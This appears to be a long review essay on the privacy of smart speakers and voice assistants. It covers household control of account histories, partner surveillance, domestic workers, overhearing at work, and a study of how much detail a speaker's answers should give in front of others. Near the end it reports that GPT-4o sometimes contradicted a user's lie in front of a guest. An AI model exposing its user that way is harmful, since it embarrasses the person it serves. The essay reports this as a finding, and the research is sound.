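American market research also shows concern rising over this period. *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly* (2020), an article on the trade news site Voicebot, reported that 33% of US adults gave worries about being recorded as a top reason for not buying a speaker, more than double the share in 2018. Concern had risen among owners too.

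This is weaker evidence that the news had an effect than it looks, because the surveys compared different groups of owners and non-owners at different times. If the least worried non-owners bought speakers between 2018 and 2020, the remaining non-owners would be more worried on average, even though nobody had changed their mind. If these new buyers were also more worried than the enthusiasts who had bought first, the average among owners would rise too. Other alarming stories also appeared in these years, such as the December 2018 press reports that an Amazon customer had received 1,700 audio files of a stranger talking to Alexa.

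Researchers would need to have asked the same people before and after the contractor story broke to isolate its effect. Existing studies do show that the news didn't create the broad order of concern. Apthorpe and colleagues published their results in 2018, before the story broke, and Americans already accepted family members as recipients and rejected most organisations. The listening scandal could explain why contractors came top in Britain, but not why household members came last.

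Concern about institutions doesn't seem to have faded since. Most of the users and bystanders in Kühtreiber's 2025 thesis were worried about the manufacturer, third parties and the state.

### Why does the order look different from Facebook?

Speaker owners worry mainly about institutions, whereas the Facebook users studied by Raynes-Goldie and by Young and Quan-Haase worried mainly about other people. Lutz and Newlands note this contrast and suggest several explanations, some of which other studies can help test.

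The best-supported explanation is that owners are close to the people they live with. That fits Nissenbaum's view of close relationships, and Abdi and colleagues found that acceptance fell steadily from partners to housemates to visitors. A kitchen speaker usually has a much smaller and better-liked audience than a Facebook account, whose audience might include an ex, a boss and a police officer. If so, the low score applies more to partners and relatives than to "other people" as a whole, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for lodgers, guests or colleagues.

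Closeness can't be the full explanation, however. Lutz and Newlands mention earlier research on the dating app Tinder, whose users also worried more about institutions than about other people. Tinder users show themselves to strangers, so if closeness explained everything, their concerns should have resembled those of the Facebook users.

A second explanation is that speakers tend to stand in shared rooms, so a recording may contain nothing new to the rest of the household. This is more plausible for a song request at dinner than for something a user said while their flatmate was out. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Abdi and colleagues' study, in which participants rejected passing voice recordings to other people in 78% of judgements.

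Lutz and Newlands also suggest that owners may not realise how other people could misuse a speaker, because news coverage has concentrated on companies. If so, owners should become more worried about the people they live with once they learn about the history page. None of these surveys tested this prediction, though interviews with housemates come closer.

Lutz and Newlands recognise that respondents may be relaxed about their household because they alone have access to the speaker's history. This could be very important, because people who answer surveys about their smart devices have often set them up themselves. In Apthorpe and colleagues' sample, 78% of those who owned a smart home device had done so. The person who controls the account can read what everybody else said to the speaker and has little reason to fear that they will read what she said. Lutz and Newlands don't give separate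 scores for account holders, the people they live with, or people who live alone and so have no household members to worry about.

The studies also used different methods, so "reversed" may be too strong a word. Raynes-Goldie observed people and listened to the concerns they raised themselves, while Lutz and Newlands asked people to score a list of risks. Someone who would never have mentioned contractors may well choose "moderate concern" when a questionnaire asks about contractors listening to private conversations. Most of the Facebook research also took place before the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, which revealed that a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data through an app. Facebook users might also have answered differently by 2019. Asking the same people about both products at the same time would show whether their concerns differ because of the technology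 or because attitudes changed over the decade.

Speaker owners resemble Facebook users more in their behaviour than in their concern scores. The Facebook users made some effort to manage what other people could see but did little about the company. Few of the British speaker owners took precautions of any kind, but their combined social concerns predicted every kind of precaution. Their combined institutional concerns predicted none, although worry about the company was an exception when considered on its own.

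## What do people who share a home worry about?

People who share a smart speaker rarely have equal control over it. In our example, the flatmate holds the account and can open its history whenever she likes. Our user can talk to the speaker, mute it or ask the flatmate to move it. A friend who comes for dinner may not notice it on the shelf. All three could be in the kitchen when Alexa announces the sertraline, but only the flatmate can change the account's settings.

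### Who decides about the speaker

In many homes one person wants the smart devices, buys them and sets them up. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) examines how these "drivers" share control with the people they live with. According to the summary in *Owning and Sharing* (Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea, 2021), drivers tended not to consult the others before installing a device, either because the others took little interest or because the relationship was unequal. Drivers also dealt with maintenance and errors, so they ended up with most of the knowledge and control. According to Frik and colleagues, when housemates disagreed about a device, the owner or installer usually made the final decision.

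*We Just Use What They Give Us*, which draws on a survey and hour-long interviews, describes a similar split between "pilot" users, who add new functions to a home, and "passenger" users, who don't. It found that the phrase in its title fairly described many homes with several users. The devices reflected the pilots' values and were harder for passengers to fit into their daily lives. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) adds that in flat-shares, several people may each bring their own devices, so there are more owners to negotiate with than in a family home.

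Men are more likely than women to control the privacy settings of smart devices at home. Despres, Ayala Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *My Best Friend's Husband Sees and Knows Everything*, surveyed 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the UK and the US about smart home devices of all kinds. Each participant answered the detailed questions about one device they had picked as especially important for their privacy. 51% of men said they had chosen that device's privacy settings for the whole household, compared with 31% of women. 29% of women said someone else at home had chosen the settings, compared with 11% of men.

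Women had less control than men even among people who used their device at least as much as anyone else at home. In that group, 96% of men and 78% of women had helped choose the device's privacy settings.

### What housemates fear from each other

For *Amazon vs. My Brother*, a Canadian study, Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov (2020) interviewed 26 adults from 21 households about the smart speakers they shared. Participants mainly worried that housemates would access their personal information, or that people would use the speaker in ways its owner hadn't intended. Their main worry about institutions was what the company did with their data.

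In UBC Engineering's *Hey Google, are my housemates using my smart speaker?*, Beznosov says participants feared that housemates could order things online, overhear private conversations or open other people's reminders, calendars and phone contacts. They knew that some of this could happen by accident. For example, a child might ask the speaker to redial the last number and reach a parent's employer.

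People's fears depended on how well they understood the speaker. Those who knew it well worried more about its errors, such as mistaking another person's voice for the main user's and giving that person access to private information. Those with only basic knowledge worried more about what their housemates might do, and sometimes feared things that couldn't happen. One man was afraid that a relative would redial a number, but his speaker couldn't redial.

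The knowledgeable participants still worried about information reaching the wrong person at home, but they blamed the speaker. This complicates the idea that owners would worry more about their household if they knew more about the technology. Neither group's fear quite fits our example of the flatmate who opens her own Alexa history and finds the sertraline request, because the speaker hasn't made an error and she hasn't broken into anything. The study had 26 participants, too few to show how common either kind of worry is.

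Participants dealt with housemates and companies in much the same way, and their strategies were all-or-nothing. Frik and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people who share speakers mostly either accept the risk or avoid it. Our user could keep asking Alexa for her reminder and hope that nobody looks, or she could go back to setting an alarm on her phone. Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov took the lack of a middle option as a sign that people weren't managing the risks effectively.

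### Manners in place of settings

Meng and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the UK: four account holders, six people who lived with a speaker on somebody else's account, and nine visitors. They were between 20 and 34 years old, and 15 were students. The study's advertisements didn't mention privacy or risk, and the interviewer used the word "privacy" only after a participant brought it up.

Five of the six residents without the account still described themselves as owners of the speaker. One of them first noticed the Echo in their shared flat when it suddenly started playing music during dinner. A flatmate had connected it to her Spotify account. The participant told her, "You should have asked before you put it there", but grew fond of the speaker, and soon everyone in the flat was using it. The participant learned only while describing the process to the interviewer that their own music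 requests played from the flatmate's Spotify account.

The sixth resident, a lawyer, never came to feel like an owner of the Google Home that a partner had put in their living room without asking. The lawyer pointed out that only the partner had accepted the terms of service, but also said, "Implicitly I agreed to this because I have not removed it". Removing it would have meant overruling the partner.

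Participants relied on etiquette rather than settings. They generally thought it was fine for a guest to play music or ask for a fact, but many objected to a guest changing the heating, unlocking doors or asking for someone's personal information. Some also thought a guest should get permission first. One account holder compared using another person's speaker uninvited to going into their house and taking food from the cupboards.

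Four visitors said they wouldn't use someone else's speaker for anything personal, such as a health question or a phone call, because the owner or other people nearby might have a record of it. If our user followed the same rule while staying with a friend, she wouldn't ask the friend's Alexa about sertraline.

Meng and colleagues argue that this etiquette works as access control, which computers usually handle with passwords and permissions. It seems to work well enough for music and light switches. But the rules participants described were mostly about who may talk to the speaker and what they may ask it to do. Few participants mentioned the history, and the rules don't cover whether the flatmate may scroll through it, so the rules give our user little protection once she has made her request.

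Etiquette also can't prevent accidents. One participant's Google Home began playing the sound of a horror film in their bedroom because a flatmate had connected to it by mistake over the shared network. Both were embarrassed. The participant said that even friends and family "do not share everything".

Guests can follow rules about a smart speaker only if they know it is there. None of the participants had told a visitor about a speaker or been warned about one by a host, although two visitors had gone to somebody's home partly to see the new device. One resident said guests didn't notice theirs because of where it stood. One visitor thought guests should know but wasn't sure whether the host or Amazon should tell them.

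### At home and in other people's homes

Most people are owners at some times and bystanders at others, but earlier researchers usually treated each participant as only one or the other. Despres and colleagues therefore asked the same people about their own homes and about homes they visited.

| | Own home | Other people's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned at least one concern about the devices | 51% | 33% |
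| Had had a conflict about a device | 19% | 5% |
| Mostly or fully satisfied with how the conflict ended | 63% | 52% |
| Knew at least some of the privacy settings | 63% | 10% |
| Did nothing to protect their privacy | 53% | 66% |

People worried less in other people's homes than in their own, even though they knew far less about the devices there. They presumably spend less time in those homes and have less to lose. Some also felt it wasn't their place to object. One participant in the UK said you have to respect how other people run their household, and a German participant said nobody visits a friend and asks for a tour of the smart devices. The low rate of conflict in other people's homes may partly reflect politeness.

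The participants described their concerns in their own words, before the researchers mentioned privacy. In both settings, they most often brought up data collection and storage, especially devices listening to conversations. Hidden or unfamiliar cameras worried them more when they were visiting.

To protect themselves from speakers, participants most often switched the speaker off at home and were careful about what they said in someone else's home. A host may never notice that a guest is avoiding a subject because of the speaker.

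Participants in Mexico reported the most conflicts in their own homes. Despres and colleagues warn that this may be due to the sample, since fewer of the Mexican participants lived alone and more were young or living with their parents. Participants were recruited through Prolific, and the German ones answered in English or Spanish, so the differences between countries should be read with some caution. The figures cover televisions, cameras and other devices as well as speakers.

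### Do owners and bystanders want different things?

Better communication may not be enough to settle conflicts if people in different positions disagree about what is acceptable. Frik and colleagues tested for such disagreement by randomly assigning American participants to imagine being either a device's owner or a bystander, such as a housemate or a domestic worker. The researchers also varied the device and how much the owner had told the bystander about it. Participants then rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data with different recipients for different purposes, giving 33,674 ratings in total.

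Whether participants imagined being the owner or the bystander had no significant effect on these ratings once the researchers controlled for the other factors. The two groups differed more over how much control bystanders should have. Of those playing owners, 44% thought it acceptable for owners to share bystanders' data, compared with 25% of those playing bystanders. Those playing owners were also more likely to say that bystanders needed no privacy controls at all (12% against 6%). The researchers assigned the roles at random, so the role itself probably caused these differences. But participants were judging imaginary situations, and an owner who actually checks the history might answer differently.

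The owner was the most acceptable recipient of a bystander's data. The owner's friends, relatives and neighbours were the least acceptable, with odds of acceptance 82% lower than for the owner. The odds were 77% lower for a third-party company's employees, and 59% lower for both the manufacturer's employees and the government. People may therefore mind a flatmate knowing about the sertraline much less than they mind her telling her sister. A survey question about "household members" would not capture the worry that a flatmate will pass information on to people outside the home.

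Telling the bystander about the device did not significantly change how acceptable people found the sharing. That seems to conflict with Meng and colleagues' study, where participants were irritated when nobody consulted them. Frik and colleagues suggest that disclosure may matter more for whether a device may collect data than for who may receive it. For example, knowing about the Echo might make our user less annoyed to find it in the kitchen, but no happier for the flatmate's sister to hear the recording. Frik and colleagues also describe research in which people had stricter consent requirements for a device owned by someone they lived with than for one owned by a holiday-let host.

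Domestic workers have particular reasons not to raise privacy concerns with their employers. Abu-Salma, Choy and colleagues (2025), in *They Didn’t Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids*, compared the views of parents with those of 25 nannies. Nannies often hesitated to ask whether there were cameras in the home, while parents assumed that nannies didn't care. Earlier researchers had found that domestic workers avoid the subject because the employer has power over them, or because asking might make the employer doubt their honesty. If the employer takes their silence for consent, the misunderstanding can last for years.

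The nannies were talking mostly about cameras here, but a nanny who takes a private call near an Echo has the same difficulty raising the issue. Research on bystanders like these has grown quickly, and *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews their concerns and the solutions that researchers have proposed.

### Children and parents

Children tend to appear in this research as a source of risk, like the child who redials a parent's employer, but they also have privacy to lose. A fifteen-year-old who asks the kitchen speaker how to tell if she is depressed may not want her mother to read the question or her brother to tease her about it. Amazon has presented parents' access to their children's recordings as a benefit, and for a five-year-old it may well be one. That access is harder to defend for a teenager, who has more reason to expect some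 privacy from her parents and may stop asking such questions without it.

Huang, Meng, Despres, Frik and their colleagues all studied adults, so their work offers little direct evidence of how children feel about relatives seeing their requests. The closest evidence comes from three adult children in Meng and colleagues' study who used a speaker on their father's account. All three felt that it was theirs too, and one called it the "Family Alexa".

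An American participant in Despres and colleagues' survey had a much worse experience with their father's security devices, and felt that he was spying. The father agreed to turn them off while the family was at home. But the participant couldn't tell whether they were off, and the father still controlled them from his own device. A teenager whose parent promises not to look at the Alexa history would likewise have no way to check.

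### Surveillance by a partner

Another American participant told Despres and colleagues that a partner had put several security cameras around their apartment, "basically to monitor my activity". Researchers of technology-facilitated abuse study how people use phones, cameras and other devices to watch, frighten or control someone, often a current or former partner. Smart speakers can add to such abuse because they are in the rooms where people talk most freely and the account holder may be the one watching.

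Someone who believes that her partner is checking her requests to a smart speaker may stop looking up information, calling friends or talking about her situation at home. This can isolate her more, even if the partner rarely checks. The person who runs a home's devices can also lock others out of them, which makes the home feel like something the partner controls. If that person moves out but keeps the account, they may still have access to the devices after the relationship ends.

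The usual ways housemates settle things fail with an abusive partner who means to break etiquette. Asking the partner to leave the speaker's history alone could start an argument or worse, and so could muting or unplugging the speaker.

Despres and colleagues cite research suggesting that women and LGBTQ people face a higher risk of such harms. They also found that women have less say over privacy settings, so a woman who comes to need those settings is less likely than a man to have chosen them. This finding doesn't show abuse, since most couples presumably decide who manages the settings without bad intent.

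It is hard to say how common this is. Despres and colleagues didn't set out to measure abuse, and the interview studies were far too small to do so. A rate for all smart devices would also be a poor guide to speakers, because a camera shows a partner much more than a speaker does. People in these relationships may be less likely to take part in a survey or to answer it frankly, particularly on a computer that the partner can see. Others won't know that anyone is watching them, so surveys of the general public will probably give too low a figure.

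### Why do surveys find so little concern?

In a British survey, smart speaker owners ranked household members last among their worries, yet interviewers keep hearing about arguments, resentment and spying. One reason is that the interviewers were looking for different things. Huang, Obada-Obieh and Beznosov planned from the start to compare worries about "insiders and outsiders of the household" (*Household Users’ Security and Privacy Concerns about Shared Smart Speakers*). Meng and colleagues let participants raise the risks themselves, and they rarely mentioned flatmates or visitors. But the British survey also asked about household members directly, so prompting can't fully explain the difference.

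People may also not think of these conflicts as privacy issues. The participant whose flatmate installed an Echo without asking was complaining about bad manners as much as about surveillance. Someone who has just had that argument could truthfully say in a survey that she isn't worried about her flatmates misusing her data.

The numbers also contradict each other less than they seem to, because a small group could be extremely worried without raising the average much. In Despres and colleagues' survey, 19% of people had had a conflict over a device at home, and many of those conflicts were about control of the device rather than privacy. Most of them were satisfied with the outcome, so only about 100 of the 1,459 participants (7%) had had a conflict that didn't end well for them.

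The findings also depend on who answers. Most of Despres and colleagues' participants (62%) had set up the device they were describing, as had most in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey. Researchers who recruit "smart speaker owners" may also get people like the five residents in Meng and colleagues' study, who feel like owners and may not realise how much more the account holder can see.

Finally, the tensions that *Alexa, Are You Listening?* reports between a speaker's main users and the people around them may fade as people get used to the speaker. The flatmate who objected to the Echo at dinner was happily using it by the time of the interview and, if surveyed then, might have given household members the lowest score for concern. People who never got used to the speaker may have stopped talking to it, and a survey of users would then leave them out.

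## What changes when others can overhear, at work or in public?

People within earshot can hear our user ask for her sertraline reminder, and can hear Alexa announce it. Deleting the speaker's history doesn't change what they heard. A speaker that processed everything on the device and sent nothing to Amazon would still have to say the reminder out loud.

A smart speaker user has more control over her request than over the answer. She can choose when and how loudly to ask, but the speaker will play a reminder set for nine o'clock no matter who is there, at the volume her flatmate last chose for music.

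People who live together often overhear each other's conversations with voice assistants, according to the review by Seymour and colleagues. At home, the user knows most of these listeners well. At work or in public, a manager or a stranger may be listening, and the user may have little control over who can hear.

### Early studies of voice and text

Typing is a useful comparison because a typed request can reach the same company without anyone nearby hearing it. In *Privacy Concerns for Use of Voice Activated Personal Assistant in the Public Space*, Easwara Moorthy and Vu (2014) asked people in an online survey how likely they would be to use a phone assistant such as Siri, or the phone's keyboard, in different situations. The situations varied by whether the place was private or public and whether the information was private.

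Participants were more careful with private information than with other information, and the difference was greater in public places and when they would have to speak. They preferred to use the assistant in private, but had no preference about where to type. They were probably thinking more about the people around them than about the company, since concern about the company should have made the place matter about as much for typing as for speaking.

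Participants were also more willing to use the assistant where they thought it was socially acceptable. Asking a phone about the weather on a bus reveals nothing private, but other passengers may still look round. In an early survey of 500 mostly American consumers, which Lifehacker Australia reported, 39% used voice assistants mainly at home, 51% in the car and only 6% in public. Cars are private, but drivers also need their hands for driving, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the pattern was due to privacy. Attitudes to talking to a device in public may also have changed since then.

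Cho (2019), in *Hey Google, can i ask you something in private*, compared voice with text for health questions to Google's assistant. The participants were 53 college students, according to *Virtual assistants can be more human like depending on the question asked* in Becker's Hospital Review. The less sensitive questions covered topics such as allergies and flu, and the more sensitive ones covered topics such as sexually transmitted diseases.

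When the question was less sensitive, speaking gave the students a stronger sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social being rather than a tool. Because of this, students with fewer privacy concerns also liked the assistant more when they spoke to it. Speaking had no such benefit with sensitive questions. The study found no significant difference between using a phone and using a smart home device, but with only 53 people it could easily have missed a modest one.

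Cho varied the question but not who was listening, so the study doesn't measure the effect of being overheard. It does suggest that an embarrassing question alone can take away a voice assistant's appeal.

People may also think a company's voice recordings are riskier than its text records. In a later study, *Voice profiles vs text transcripts*, Cho Snyder (2025) found that users saw less privacy risk when an assistant personalised its service using transcripts alone than when it also used voice profiles. This makes comparing typing with speaking a slightly less precise test of concern about being overheard, because typing also keeps the user's voice out of the company's records. But concern about voice recordings wouldn't explain why Easwara Moorthy and Vu's participants cared where they spoke.

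### Shame in public, guilt in private

Embarrassment may discourage people from using voice assistants at all. Kowalczuk and Musial (2024), in *The impact of self-conscious emotions on the continuance intention*, analysed responses from 860 users in Germany. They compared four situations, in which users were either alone or with friends and in either a private or a public place, and estimated how four emotions were related to users' intention to keep using the assistant.

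Pride was associated with a stronger intention to keep using the device in every situation. Shame was associated with a weaker intention in public places, and guilt was associated with a weaker intention in private places. Vicarious embarrassment, which people feel on someone else's behalf, had no significant effect in any situation.

Psychologists often describe shame as a feeling about oneself, frequently about how one appears to others, and guilt as a feeling about something one has done. If so, it makes sense that shame would matter more where strangers can listen. But a user can feel ashamed of talking to a machine on a train even if she only asks for the time, so shame isn't a measure of privacy concern. The outcome measured was also what people intended to do, not what they did. The influence could also run the other way, since people who often use an assistant may stop feeling awkward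 about it.

### Employers and colleagues

At work, a voice assistant can expose someone to colleagues and the employer at once. For *AI-Based Digital Assistants in the Workplace*, Jackson and Panteli (2024) interviewed people in organisations in depth and studied the idioms they used about digital assistants. The participants saw advantages, such as less monotonous work and more time for valuable tasks. Jackson and Panteli also identified challenges, including tracking and privacy, transparency, trust, and a sense that the assistants were hard to control or predict.

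Stephen Jackson followed this in 2025 with a study of privacy concerns about voice assistants at work. Warin, Tang and colleagues, in *Alexa, Do Not Say That in Front of my Boss!* (2026), sum up the main concerns in Jackson's study as surveillance and professional reputation. These match the two sources of threat fairly well, with surveillance relating to the employer's records and reputation to what colleagues overhear.

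The two threats also make each other worse. A colleague who hears the sertraline reminder might mention it to a manager, who could then wonder whether our user is coping with her job. If she were then passed over for promotion, she might never find out why. At home she could ask the flatmate to move the speaker, but an employee may not want to explain to a manager why the office speaker bothers her.

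A domestic worker's workplace is someone else's home. In *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, some participants found traces of previous workers' data, such as voice histories, on their employers' smart speakers. This made them more aware of how little control they had over their own data. A worker who finds a previous worker's voice history can guess that her employer, and perhaps the next worker, will be able to find hers.

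Participants in that study were particularly worried about speakers with memory functions, and felt that the monitoring went well beyond their job into their personal lives. Live-in workers are the most affected, because they have no other home to go to in the evening. If a live-in worker asks the kitchen speaker for a medication reminder, the request goes through her employer's account.

### What should the speaker say in front of the boss?

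Warin and colleagues ran the most detailed study of what people want a speaker to say when others are listening. Between August and October 2025, they surveyed 944 smart speaker owners in Germany and Singapore. All lived with a partner, had at least one coworker, and had a friend who visited regularly.

Each participant named a real partner, friend, coworker and boss, and answered 18 questions about how close they were to each. The researchers then put those names into short scenes. In the home scenes, the participant was alone, with the partner or with the friend. In the work scenes, which took place in a private office, the participant was alone, with the coworker or with the boss. Participants saw four of twelve possible scenarios, covering money, health, travel and social life, and repeated each one with different people present.

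For every scene they chose between three things the speaker could say, which gave low, medium or high detail. One scenario is almost identical to our user's:

- Low detail: "Reminder to take care of yourself today."
- Medium detail: "Reminder to take your medication today."
- High detail: "Reminder to take your antidepressant today."

The German participants most often chose the medium version in every setting, even in front of the boss. Participants in Singapore most often chose the low version in front of a friend or a boss, and the medium version in the other settings. Neither group most often chose the version that mentioned an antidepressant, even for when they were at home alone. Our user could get much the same protection by asking Alexa to remind her about "the nine o'clock thing".

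Warin and colleagues report their main results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when one thing changes. With an odds ratio of 0.70, odds of 1 fall to 0.70, so the chance falls from 50% to about 41%, which is a drop of about nine percentage points, not 30.

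| Change in the scene | Odds ratio for a more detailed answer | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Friend in place of partner | 0.92, not significant | 48% |
| Coworker in place of partner | 0.83 | 45% |
| Boss in place of partner | 0.70 | 41% |
| Speaker contradicts the user's lie | 0.41 | 29% |
| Health in place of bus times | 0.20 | 17% |
| Money or social life in place of bus times | 0.15 | 13% |

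The first three rows compare people to whom the participant is equally close. After controlling for closeness, partners and friends didn't differ significantly, but bosses and coworkers still did. Warin and colleagues conclude that what people will share in front of friends depends on how close they are, while a professional role makes people less willing to share, regardless of closeness.

That conclusion is plausible for bosses, but the study's design can't fully support it. Bosses and coworkers appeared only at work, and partners and friends only at home, so the study can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the place. Participants wanted less detail at work even when they were alone, which suggests that the place matters too. The evidence is weaker for coworkers than for bosses, because participants' choices in front of a coworker didn't differ significantly from those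 in front of a friend. Warin and colleagues suggest studying bosses outside the office, which would help to separate the two effects.

The topic had by far the largest effect, but the size of that effect partly depends on how the researchers wrote the answers. The most detailed answer about the bus gave its number and arrival time, whereas the most detailed answer about a money transfer gave account numbers, so it isn't surprising that more people were happy with the bus answer.

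### How much do closeness and general concern matter?

Warin and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.26 for closeness and describe it as the effect of one point on the scale. But the scale runs from 0 to 72, and the German participants gave their partners an average of 63 points and their bosses 30. If each point multiplied the odds by 1.26, the odds of a more detailed answer would be about 2,000 times higher with a typical partner than with a typical boss. People's choices varied far less than that.

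The researchers almost certainly standardised the scores, so that one unit means one standard deviation, although they don't report this in the paper. The standard errors also suggest it, because they are nearly equal for closeness (0.033) and general privacy concern (0.034). That would be a strange coincidence if one scale ran to 72 and the other from 1 to 7.

Judging by the averages and spreads in the paper, a standard deviation in closeness is roughly 15 points. German participants were typically a little over two standard deviations closer to their partner than to their boss, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6, a believable effect. The odds ratio of 0.70 for role alone therefore understates the difference most people would experience, since few are as close to their boss as to their partner. Combining role and closeness gives an odds ratio of a little over 0.4, which would turn a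 50% chance into about 30%.

People with more general privacy concern wanted slightly less detail (odds ratio 0.91). If this score was also standardised, the odds ratio between someone fairly unconcerned and someone fairly concerned (one standard deviation below and above the average) is about 0.83. That difference is small but not negligible, and is the same as the difference between a partner and a coworker.

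The type of concern probably explains much of this weak result. The questionnaire's developers designed it to measure institutional concern, meaning concern about how organisations handle data collection, errors, improper access and unauthorised secondary use, but the choice was about what a person in the room would hear. Warin and colleagues didn't measure social concern separately, so their result can't show whether it matters. The result fits the British survey by Lutz and Newlands, in which combined social concerns predicted people's precautions and combined institutional concerns didn't.

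Warin and colleagues also argue that situations predict people's choices far better than personal traits do. They compare statistical models by AIC, a score on which lower is better. Models of personal traits, habits and opinions scored above 39,000, a model of the situation scored 36,388 and the final model scored 26,737. The final model's score can't be compared with the others, because AIC can only compare models of the same data and the final model left out every scene in which the participant was alone. All the models also gave each participant their own baseline, which accounts for many of the stable differences between people and leaves less for traits to explain. The situation clearly matters a lot, but these scores understate how much differences between people matter.

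### When the speaker contradicts a lie

In some scenarios, the participant told a small lie and the speaker corrected it. In one, the participant turned down a dinner invitation by claiming to have plans, and the speaker could then announce that they had no appointments on Friday at seven. Current speakers don't usually join in conversations like this, but Warin and colleagues expect that assistants built on language models may start to.

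The odds ratio of 0.41 applies to the German participants. Those in Singapore reacted less strongly, with an odds ratio of about 0.56. They also wanted somewhat more detail in the honest scenes, even though they scored slightly higher on general privacy concern. Warin and colleagues suggest that Singapore's more collectivist culture might explain this, but they warn against treating differences between two samples as national traits. The samples also differed in gender and speaker brand, for example. Women made up 64% of the Singapore sample and 48% of the German one, and most Germans used Amazon speakers while most Singaporeans used Google's.

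The study probably understates how much people dislike having a false excuse exposed, because the device spoke aloud in all three options. When participants pretended they had to catch a bus, even the least detailed answer told them they could stay a bit longer. One German participant wrote that the speaker "has no business reporting here", and another asked for no voice announcement.

These scenarios show that an overheard answer can do harm without revealing anything sensitive. A free Friday evening is hardly a secret, but it hurts when the person who invited you learns from it that you didn't want to come. A privacy setting that protects only health or financial information would not prevent this.

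The participants only imagined being in these scenarios, and just 8% of the Germans and 17% of the Singaporeans used a smart speaker at work. The Germans also found the scenarios with lies less plausible than the others. Because every participant lived with a partner, we can learn little from this sample about people like our user, who shares a flat with somebody she may not be close to.

### A discretion mode

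Warin and colleagues propose a "discretion mode" for smart speakers. If the speaker heard a voice other than the main user's, it would give less detailed answers or send a notification to the user's phone. A red light could show that the mode was on, and the user could turn the mode off by voice.

This would help our user if the flatmate were chatting in the kitchen just before nine, but the speaker wouldn't detect her if she were reading quietly. The mode would also treat everyone alike, although participants wanted more detail in front of a partner than in front of a boss. Some couples would probably find this annoying and switch the mode off.

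A more advanced version could learn particular people's voices and adjust its answers to each person. Warin and colleagues point out that this would be the most invasive option for bystanders, who might not agree to let a company process and store samples of their voices. It would reduce the threat from other people but create a new one from the company. Users could instead tell the speaker that guests are coming, which needs no new data but is easy to forget. A smart doorbell could also trigger the change, if manufacturers agreed on common standards.

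Moving the message to a screen doesn't guarantee privacy either. *Social acceptability of voice based smartwatch search* (Efthymiou and Halvey, 2016) describes research in which people near a smartwatch wearer could read the watch's screen and were likely to tell the wearer what it showed.

A language model could in principle judge what to say without fixed rules. Warin and colleagues gave their scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models broadly followed the participants' pattern and were most guarded in front of a boss. They were often more cautious than the participants, except about money. Telling them that the user lived in Germany or Singapore made no significant difference. When the models wrote their own answers, Claude often suggested sending a message to the phone, but GPT sometimes corrected a user's lie in front of a guest. Newer models have since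 replaced all three, so these results are useful as a list of mistakes to test for, but they aren't evidence of how today's assistants behave.

### When the other person is wearing the recorder

Wearable assistants extend the problem beyond the home and the office. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, October 2026) reports criticism of two wearable recorders, the Bee Frontier and the Bee Eclipse. Jeff Williams, a security specialist and former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, said that the consent prompt and the indicator light reach the wearer and not the people being recorded. Amazon pointed to safeguards including an automatic shutoff and reminders for wearers to ask permission.

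Suppose our user meets a friend in a café and tells her about the sertraline while the friend is wearing one of these devices. Our user chose to tell her friend, not Amazon, and she may have checked that nobody at the next table was listening. Lowering her voice wouldn't help, because the device would pick up anything she said loudly enough for her friend to hear.

Our user faces a social threat because her friend decided to record her, and an institutional one because the company behind the friend's device may process what she said. She depends on her friend for protection from both. If the friend follows Amazon's reminder and asks first, our user can refuse or change the subject, but if the friend forgets, our user may never know she was recorded. She also never accepted Amazon's terms for the device and has no account where she could find or delete the recording.

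A visitor can learn that a friend has an Echo in the kitchen and be careful there, but it is much harder to keep track of the listening devices people are wearing. *Overhearing LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey of assistants that listen to human conversations and offer suggestions, warns that such devices may record passers-by in public without their knowledge or consent. It also notes that investigators may be able to obtain the recordings, and that an authoritarian state could use them to watch a whole population. In a 2019 study it cites, fewer than half of the people surveyed said they would be comfortable with an "always-listening" device recording in their private spaces, even though the device would be their own and they could switch it off.

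## What are cognitive and emotional trust in a voice assistant?

When our user asks Alexa for her nine o'clock reminder, she takes a risk, because she can't see what Amazon does with the request or be sure that her flatmate won't look it up. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature…* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) sets out how researchers usually define trust. In a widely used definition from 1995, Mayer and colleagues called it a "willingness to be vulnerable" to another party, based on an expectation of how that party will act, whether or not one can monitor them.

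Our user can trust the speaker in this sense and still worry about it. She can think there is a real chance that a reviewer will hear her request and be willing to make it anyway. People may also use a speaker without trusting it. Somebody who only asks Alexa about the weather has very little to lose, and a lodger may use the landlord's speaker because it is the easiest way to turn on the lights.

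### Reasons and feelings

In 1985 the sociologists Lewis and Weigert argued that trust has both a cognitive and an emotional basis. The cognitive basis is evidence that somebody deserves trust, which they called "good reasons". The emotional basis is the bond between people, which helps explain why a breach of trust can cause outrage as well as disappointment.

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, turned this idea into a questionnaire. He wrote 48 statements, had 11 experts sort them, and eventually kept 11. He then asked 194 managers and professionals how far they agreed with each one about a particular colleague, on a scale from 1 to 7. They included:

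- Cognitive trust: "This person approaches his/her job with professionalism and dedication." Another statement was that the colleague's track record gave no reason to doubt their competence.
- Emotional trust: "We have a sharing relationship." Another was that both people would feel a sense of loss if one of them moved to a different job.

*The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption of Recommendation Agents* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) applied the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust to software that helps online shoppers choose products. A program won't feel loss when a customer leaves, so emotional trust in software means feeling secure and comfortable relying on it. With a smart speaker, a user might express cognitive trust by saying "Alexa gets my reminders right" and emotional trust by saying "I feel comfortable relying on Alexa".

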